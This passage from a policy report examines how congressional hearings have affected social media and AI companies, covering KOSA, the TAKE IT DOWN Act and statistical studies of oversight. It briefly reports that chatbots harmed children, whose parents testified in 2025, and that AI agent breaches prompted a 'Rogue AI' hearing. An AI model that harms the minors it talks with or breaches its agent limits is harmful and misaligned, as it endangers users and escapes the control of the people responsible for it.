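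Enforcement took almost two more years. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, two days before it took effect. Trump, who had changed his mind about TikTok, repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. In January 2026 TikTok transferred its American business to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent limit. Critics continued to question ByteDance's role because the venture licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm. Even a specific statute that the Supreme Court had upheld therefore still depended on the president's willingness to enforce it.

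States had less success. Montana passed its own ban in May 2023, but a federal judge blocked it before it took effect.

### Five executives in January 2024

On January 31, 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Zuckerberg, Chew, Evan Spiegel of Snap, Linda Yaccarino of X and Jason Citron of Discord about the sexual exploitation of children online. Zuckerberg and Chew came voluntarily, but the committee had to subpoena the other three and asked US marshals to deliver Citron's subpoena.

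Senators asked the executives one by one whether they supported particular bills, which made evasion obvious. Several of the bills would have let victims sue the platforms. Hawley pressed Zuckerberg to apologize to the families in the room. Zuckerberg stood, turned to them and apologized, but did not agree to a fund to compensate them.

One law, the REPORT Act, was signed within months of the hearing, in May 2024. It requires platforms to report child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, and to preserve evidence for longer. The Senate had passed it the previous December, before the hearing, so the hearing could have helped it only in the House. The bills to let victims sue did not pass.

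Meta was already under pressure from the states' lawsuits and from Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer who had testified in November 2023 about harm to teenagers on Instagram. On January 9, the company announced new restrictions on what teenagers could see, and on January 25 it announced tighter limits on messages from strangers. The lawsuits and Béjar's testimony could explain the content of both announcements, but the hearing better explains why they came in the same month.

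### What became of promises made just before a hearing

Social media companies had been announcing changes just before hearings for years before OpenAI began doing so regularly. Enough time has passed to check what those companies did next.

| Announcement | Time before hearing | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram Kids paused, September 2021 | 3 days | Meta does not appear to have revived it |
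| Instagram's break reminders and plan for parental tools, December 2021 | 1 day | Reminders launched at once, parental tools in March 2022; both optional |
| TikTok's 60-minute daily limit for minors, March 2023 | About 3 weeks | Teenagers could enter a passcode and continue |
| Snap's support for the Kids Online Safety Act, January 2024 | 6 days | Snap kept supporting it; the bill is not law |
| X's plan to hire 100 moderators, January 2024 | 5 days | No public count shows whether it did |
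| Meta's limits on messages to teenagers, January 2024 | 6 days | Became part of Instagram's Teen Accounts |

Instagram Kids is the clearest success, although Meta promised only to pause the project and Mosseri still defended the idea. The promise was also easy to keep, since it required no action, and anyone could have seen if the company went back on it.

TikTok's time limit barely reduced teenagers' use in tests, according to internal documents that became public through Kentucky's lawsuit in 2024. Average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. The company had also planned to judge the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. TikTok said the documents were quoted out of context. If they are accurate, the company delivered the tool it had announced, but with almost none of the benefit a parent would have expected.

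Snap was the first large platform to endorse the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), even though a trade group it belonged to opposed the bill. Its support helped the sponsors, who could say that at least one company thought the rules were workable. Congress hasn't enacted KOSA or the AI model licensing that Microsoft supported in 2023, so neither company has yet had to pay to comply with what it endorsed.

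X said it would hire the 100 moderators for a new office in Austin, Texas, by the end of 2024, to work mainly on child sexual exploitation. It had cut its safety staff heavily after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. In May 2024 the European Commission noted that, according to X's own reports, its moderation team had shrunk by almost 20 percent since the previous October. This doesn't prove X broke the promise, since it might have hired people in Austin while cutting more elsewhere. But a promise to add 100 people does little to guarantee a larger team unless the company also says how many it will keep.

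The table includes only announcements that attracted attention, so it can't show what share of such promises companies keep. In September 2025, Béjar and academic researchers published tests of 47 safety tools for teenagers on Instagram, regardless of when they were announced. They judged 30 ineffective or no longer available. Meta called the report misleading. An equally broad test of the AI companies' protections for minors would be more informative than tracking only the few that made headlines.

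### The Kids Online Safety Act

KOSA is the most important bill to come out of the Haugen hearings. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in February 2022. It followed Wall Street Journal reporting and five subcommittee hearings, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety* (2026). The senators who wrote the bill had held the hearings and had an interest in presenting them as important, but the order of events and the bill's content support their account. Its independent audits and support for research resemble what Haugen wanted.

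On July 30, 2024, six months after the executives' hearing, the Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass KOSA together with COPPA 2.0, an update of children's privacy law. The House never voted on the package. Some House Republicans feared the bill would lead platforms to censor lawful speech, and civil liberties groups had similar objections.

KOSA's sponsors tried again in 2025 after changing some of the wording, which won endorsements from X and Apple, according to The Washington Times (2026). Meanwhile, House Republicans wrote their own version and put it into a larger package, the KIDS Act, which also covers online games and AI chatbots. The House passed the package 267 to 117 on June 29, 2026, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. No version of KOSA had passed the House before, according to SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill*.

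The two chambers disagree most about a duty of care. The Senate bill would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in designing features to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors. The House bill would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address specified harms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). A company could more easily satisfy the House version than the Senate version by writing a good policy and leaving its product mostly unchanged.

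The two bills also cover different harms. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the Senate bill's duty of care would cover eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The House bill would require policies on threats such as violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales. The House package would also make platforms offer controls over features that encourage compulsive use, but its main safety requirement seems to leave out the mental health harms that made Haugen's documents famous.

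Blumenthal called the House version "dead in the Senate", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). Frank Pallone, the House committee's senior Democrat, defended it as a minimum that would let states pass stronger laws. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate version by voice vote. According to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), this cleared it for the full Senate, but the two chambers still had to reconcile their versions. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will expire on January 3.

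KOSA has also become a bargaining chip in the dispute over state AI laws. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration was offering to support KOSA, federal age verification, and a bill on unauthorized digital replicas of people if Congress blocked state AI laws. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) also connected the disputes over children's online safety and AI. Under such a deal, Congress could pass a bill that grew out of hearings on Instagram and, in exchange, block the state laws that now make AI companies follow their own safety frameworks.

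### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the laws that passed

Congress moved much faster on intimate images shared without the subject's consent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish such images, including ones made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, the House passed it by 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. Platforms have had to comply with the removal rule since May 19, 2026.

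The January 2024 hearing may have helped by drawing attention to the sexual exploitation of children, but it's hard to give the hearing much credit. The bill owed more to victims such as Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude images of her, and later to the support of the first lady, Melania Trump. Several large platforms also backed the bill. It required them to remove specific images, a much narrower duty than designing their whole product with care.

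| Measure | Furthest point | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Ads Act | Introduced | Never enacted |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | House committee, 53–2 | Expired |
| American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | House subcommittee | Expired |
| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | House subcommittee hearing | Not enacted |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Passed Senate 91–3 in 2024 | New version through Senate committee; not enacted |
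| KIDS Act, 2026 | Passed House 267–117 | Awaiting Senate action |
| REPORT Act | Signed May 2024 | In force |
| TikTok law | Signed April 2024 | In force; American business restructured |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Signed May 2025 | In force |

The three laws that passed concern one foreign-owned app, the reporting of crimes against children, and a specific kind of abusive image. None sets general rules for how American platforms collect data or design their products. Most of the frontier AI bills resemble the broad proposals that failed. The GUARD Act, which covers chatbots and children, is narrower, but its age checks raise some of the same free speech objections as KOSA.

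### AI beside the older cases

| Case | Speed of company response | Permanence of changes | Federal law | State law | Refusal to testify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Days after press reports | Several lasted; FTC order made some binding | No general privacy law | California within 79 days; 21 states by 2026 | None by Zuckerberg |
| Instagram, 2021 | Two weeks after leak | Instagram Kids stayed off; other tools mixed | KOSA not enacted | California design code, largely blocked | Zuckerberg did not appear; Mosseri did |
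| TikTok, 2023 | Before the hearing | Weak time limit; new ownership in 2026 | Sale-or-ban law in 13 months | Montana ban, blocked | None |
| Five executives, 2024 | Days or weeks before | Mixed | REPORT Act | No clear link | Three needed subpoenas |
| Frontier AI, 2023–26 | Days to weeks after most scandals | Several safety frameworks weakened | None on catastrophic risk | California, then New York and Illinois | Altman declined in 2026; no subpoena |

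AI companies asked for rules unusually early. Altman proposed licensing less than six months after ChatGPT's release and before any state had passed a frontier AI law. Facebook was 14 years old when Zuckerberg first testified to Congress, and the companies that asked for a privacy law in September 2018 wanted to avoid one that California had already passed. This difference had narrowed by 2025, when Altman also complained to senators about the prospect of 50 sets of state rules.

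The AI companies' early promises were also much broader than those of social media companies, which mostly made promises one at a time, about a single product or feature. Seven AI companies, and later fifteen, made the same eight promises to the White House before any federal statute covered frontier models. Auditors can compare companies that make the same promise, but a narrow promise is usually easier to check. Anyone can confirm that Instagram Kids does not exist, while the White House commitments were hard to score because they were vaguely worded.

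Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking its privacy promises because the FTC had a formal order to enforce. The 2023 White House commitments and the September 2026 accord are not orders of that kind. California's SB 53 comes closer to one for safety frameworks, but its fines are far smaller.

Committees also pushed harder for social media executives to testify than for AI executives. In October 2020 the Senate Commerce Committee voted to authorize subpoenas for Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Twitter's Jack Dorsey, and all three then agreed to testify. The Judiciary Committee issued subpoenas in 2024 when executives resisted testifying. Altman declined to appear at the "Rogue AI" hearing in 2026 and was not subpoenaed.

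## What statistical research finds about the effects of hearings

The AI and social media cases are few, and nearly all involve famous companies. Political scientists have studied thousands of ordinary hearings, so they can compare problems that got a hearing with similar problems that did not. Most of this research is about federal agencies and presidents, and very little is about companies.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

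McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that members of Congress would rather respond to outsiders' complaints ("fire alarms") than look for problems through routine oversight ("police patrols"). Patrols take up staff time and often turn up problems that no voter has noticed, whereas a complaint comes from someone who already cares. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) add that responding to a complaint lets a committee look good to interest groups and constituents.

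Most hearings on AI companies' conduct have been responses to an alarm. Former employees raised one before the September 2024 hearing, bereaved parents did so in 2025, and the agent breaches led to the "Rogue AI" hearing. The first hearings, in 2023, don't fit well as either alarm responses or patrols, since no particular failure had prompted them and the senators mainly wanted ideas for a law. In a real patrol, a committee would ask every frontier developer for the same incident figures each quarter, whether or not there had been a scandal.

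Congress can rely on warnings about a company only if the people who see a problem are free to report it, which is why OpenAI's old exit agreements mattered to Congress. When a scandal leads to a hearing, it is also hard to separate the hearing's effect from the scandal's.

### Do agencies' failings stop after a hearing?

Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, dealt with this difficulty by comparing similar failings. He collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from 1991 to 2012, taken from inspectors general, Congress's auditors and the editorial pages of two newspapers. He matched each failing that led to a hearing within a year with one that did not. The two had to concern the same subject, occur during the same two-year Congress, and be as alike as possible in nine other ways, such as how often the newspapers had criticized them. He then checked whether the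 same kind of problem recurred at the agency in the following year.

The failings recurred 40.9 percent of the time without a hearing and 33.3 percent of the time with one. Feinstein describes this difference of 7.6 percentage points as an 18.5 percent reduction, which is correct in relative terms. The table shows the difference in whole numbers.

| Of every 100 failings | Recurred | Did not recur |
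|---|---|---|
| Without a hearing | 41 | 59 |
| With a hearing | 33 | 67 |

A hearing therefore prevented a recurrence for about one failing in 13. Of the 67 failings that did not recur after a hearing, about 59 would not have recurred even without one. Unless hearings sometimes make things worse, they prevented the recurrence in only about one in nine of those 67 cases. At the rate of one in 13, the fourteen main AI hearings since May 2023 would have stopped about one problem from recurring, if each had dealt with one problem.

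Feinstein estimates that hearings prevent 47 recurrences a year. His own rates suggest about 18, which is 7.6 percent of the roughly 236 failings that got a hearing in an average year.

One of his examples shows how uneven the results can be. After Firestone tire failures caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress ordered the federal road safety agency to build a system for spotting defects. The agency was late, House members criticized it at a hearing in February 2002, and it finished the first phase that year. At the same hearing, members complained about an overdue rule on tire pressure warnings, which the agency still hadn't completed in September 2004. The agency had dealt with a third criticism, about inconsistent recall decisions, without any member raising it.

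Feinstein's study sorted failings into 42 broad subjects, so a "recurrence" may be a different problem of the same general kind. He also could not match cases on every relevant factor, such as whether a failing was a legislator's pet cause. For the most politically sensitive failings, the estimated reduction was 14.6 percent, but the data are also consistent with no effect. This may be the more relevant result for AI safety, which is also politically sensitive.

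### A test with dollars

Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied improper payments, a failing that is easier to measure. These are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Both parties want fewer of them, and Congress has held dozens of hearings on the subject. Ban and Hill used data from 2000 to 2021 to compare agencies whose officials had testified about these payments with agencies whose officials had not.

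Ban and Hill found that after a hearing, the share of an agency's payments that were improper fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year, or 0.17 when they looked at individual programs. These changes are small compared with the average rate, which rose from 4.0 percent in 2005 to 5.9 percent in 2021. For a highway program that made $697 million in improper payments in one year, they calculate that the typical effect of oversight would be a reduction of $99 million. One of their alternative methods showed no substantial effect.

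The rate also seemed to rise in the year of the hearing itself, although that estimate is very uncertain. Ban and Hill think officials were looking harder and finding more errors. Likewise, if an AI developer reported twice as many incidents after a hearing, its models might be no more dangerous than before.

### Investigations and a president's popularity

A hearing can also damage its target without correcting anything. In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) identified 3,507 hearings held between 1953 and 2006 on alleged misconduct in the executive branch, and compared the number of hearing days each month with the president's approval rating. Committees may investigate a president because he is already unpopular, so Kriner and Schickler used the number of days Congress was in session to isolate the effect of the hearings. That number affects how many hearings take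 place but has no obvious effect of its own on a president's popularity.

In a given month, twenty days of hearings on specific charges of misconduct lowered the president's approval rating by about 2.5 points. A single day lowered it by 0.13 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. The 9,761 oversight hearings that involved no specific charge of misconduct had no measurable effect.

Kriner and Schickler also ran an experiment in April 2011 to separate the effect of an investigation from the effect of the scandal itself. They showed 1,167 American adults different versions of a news story about the Obama administration's rules on greenhouse gases. Among people who read only that the rules were coming, 48 percent approved of Obama. Approval was 8 points lower among those who read that a Democratic-led Senate committee was investigating an abuse of power, and 5.5 points lower among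 those who read that a Republican-led House committee was doing so. When the story attributed the same charge to "some political observers", approval was 47 percent.

The second of those drops was only borderline significant, and the participants were younger on average than the country's population. Still, this is good evidence that a committee can make an accusation more damaging. Researchers could easily repeat the experiment with a story about a frontier developer and ask readers whether they trust the company or would use its products.

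### Speeches, questions and witnesses

Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand* measured how much House members use hearings to make political statements instead of seeking information. Online workers read pairs of paragraphs from hearings and chose the one with more grandstanding. Software trained on their choices then gave a score from 0 to 100 to each of about a million statements from 12,820 hearings held between 1997 and 2016.

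Park argues that members make speeches when they have little power to make laws. The same member scored 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when the president's party did not control the House, and 1.3 points higher when it did. These differences are modest, since a member's score typically varied by about 4.3 points from one Congress to another. Committee chairs, who have more power, scored about 4 points lower than other members when they spoke.

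Lewallen, Park and Theriault found more grandstanding at hearings about problems than at hearings about solutions or how to carry them out (*Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, 2024). If that pattern held for AI, the "Rogue AI" hearing would have had more grandstanding than the 2023 hearing on principles for regulation. But Park studied only the House, and twelve of the fourteen main AI hearings were in the Senate.

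What Congress learns also depends on whom it invites. *How Are Politicians Informed* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) classified the witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018. Government officials made up 25 percent of the witnesses, corporations 9 percent, and think tanks and universities 8 percent. The paper also counted words associated with analysis, such as those for data and estimates, in a smaller set of House transcripts. Officials and researchers used the highest share of these words, and ordinary citizens and religious groups the lowest. The gap was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923, and the method doesn't measure the quality of the analysis.

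A witness with a low score can still be useful. The parents who testified in 2025 had no statistics on how often chatbots harm children, but they knew what the chatbots had told their own children.

Committees invite more experts when they are exploring a subject than when they are considering a particular bill. Most of the AI hearings were exploratory, which may be one reason so many academics testified. Committees have had less technical help since 1995, when Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members fairly neutral advice on new technologies. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied most on Congress's own experts invited far fewer scientific and technical witnesses afterward. Committees without their own technical staff or witnesses have to rely more on what the companies tell them.

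Businesses and their trade groups supplied about 17 percent of all witnesses since 1960. By comparison, even Leach's lowest figure for the technology industry's share of witnesses in the "Oversight of AI" series, 38 percent, is high. The absence of labor unions is less surprising, because they supplied only 2.3 percent of witnesses overall, and a random group of 21 would include none about three times in five.

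### What happens to companies that testify

Research on companies deals mostly with share prices, and the results conflict. Ridge, Ingram and colleagues (2019) studied 622 testimonies from Fortune 500 companies between 2004 and 2014, according to Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony*. They found that a company's shares did better than expected around the time its representative testified. The effect was larger when the witness was senior, spoke for longer or appeared before a committee with direct authority over the subject. The researchers believe investors see testimony as a sign of political influence.

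*A source of new information*, a University of Texas study, covered 99 listed companies at 117 hearings on business regulation between 2000 and 2005. It found that the companies' shares fell instead, most of all after Senate hearings and for companies in politically sensitive businesses.

The different samples may explain the disagreement. A hearing on regulation is more likely to threaten a company's profits than the average hearing, where its witness may just be giving advice. Neither result shows whether a company behaved better afterwards. A share price could rise because investors expect no new rules, even if the committee wanted some. This method also could not have been used on OpenAI or Anthropic when their chief executives testified in 2023 and 2025, because neither company had publicly traded shares.

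Cuny (2022) comes closer to measuring companies' conduct by examining how they advertise when their industry repeatedly has to testify. Advertising is an attractive response because, as Cuny notes, a company can change it quickly and easily to improve its image. Companies could therefore respond to a committee's security concerns by changing their advertising instead of improving their security.

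Research on companies' conduct is lacking partly because of how researchers collect their data. Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, for instance, counted only inquiries aimed at the federal government. But The Lugar Center's *Agency Conduct* describes an index that puts private sector oversight in its own category, which gives researchers a starting point. They could match companies that a committee had questioned with rivals that had done much the same thing but had not faced a hearing, and see which ones did it again. To detect an effect as small as Feinstein's, they would need about 630 cases of each kind, far more than the AI industry alone can supply.

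### Do the findings apply to AI companies?

Whether Feinstein's findings apply to AI companies depends on why hearings work, which he does not claim to know. He mainly suggests that agencies fear what Congress might do next. Congress can punish an agency through its budget, but it would normally have to pass a new law to punish an AI company. Feinstein also found that committees hold more hearings when a threat of legislation is believable. His results therefore come disproportionately from cases in which Congress was in a strong position, which it was not with AI companies in September 2026.

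Ban and Hill describe hearings as a way for Congress to tell officials which of their duties to put first. This explanation fits frontier developers poorly because they answer to their owners and customers and, unlike agencies, do not exist to carry out laws that Congress wrote.

Embarrassment, which Feinstein also suggests as an explanation, may affect companies more than agencies. People who distrust OpenAI can use a competitor's chatbot, and its researchers can take jobs elsewhere, but taxpayers can't choose a different tax agency. Companies may therefore respond faster than agencies when a change is visible and cheap, such as a new parental control. For expensive changes that outsiders can't see, such as better protection of model weights, Feinstein's estimate of 7.6 points is probably closer to the maximum effect than to the average.

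### Are hearings just theater?

Critics of hearings say members perform for the cameras and little else happens. *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023) tested whether voters reward such performances, using House hearings from 1997 to 2016. Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021), which covered an early version of the research, reported that members who grandstanded more than in the previous Congress tended to gain vote share. If a speech wins votes whether or not the problem is solved, a member has little reason to follow up. The small effects that Ban and Hill found for hearings on improper payments fit this view. That subject attracts less grandstanding than most, so hearings with more grandstanding might have even less effect.

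But members who investigate for selfish reasons can still do useful work. Kriner and Schickler note that passing a law benefits Congress as a whole, while leading an investigation brings publicity to the members who do it. Without that publicity, fewer members might investigate. In a later book with the same title, Kriner and Schickler extended their data to nearly 13,000 days of hearings since 1898 and argued that investigations can change policy as well as opinion.

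*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) describes oversight as both a symbol and a signal. An angry speech may please voters and also warn the witness that the committee is paying attention. One committee's chief oversight counsel told Ban and Hill that "when we yell at the [agency], it actually does matter". The counsel had an obvious interest in believing this, but the 2011 experiment supports the idea that an official accusation has an effect by itself.

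Hearings also produce a transcript that reporters, lawyers and later committees can use, and witnesses who lie risk prosecution. Altman's retreat from supporting licensing is easy to document because the Senate printed what he said in 2023. None of these statistical studies measures the value of such a record, since its effect may come years later through someone else's lawsuit or news story.

The studies may also miss changes that come before a hearing. Feinstein notes that an agency might give in to avoid one, just as a defendant might settle to avoid a trial. His method would not count this as an effect of hearings, because none took place. Some announcements that AI and social media companies made shortly before testifying could be a milder version of this, although the hearings went ahead.

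Nobody seems to have tested directly whether theatrical hearings achieve less than quiet ones. Park's scores and Feinstein's list of failings overlap from 1997 to 2012, so researchers could check whether failings recurred more often after House hearings with more grandstanding. They would have to compare failings that had attracted similar attention, because the most notorious failings probably draw the most grandstanding and may also be the hardest to fix.
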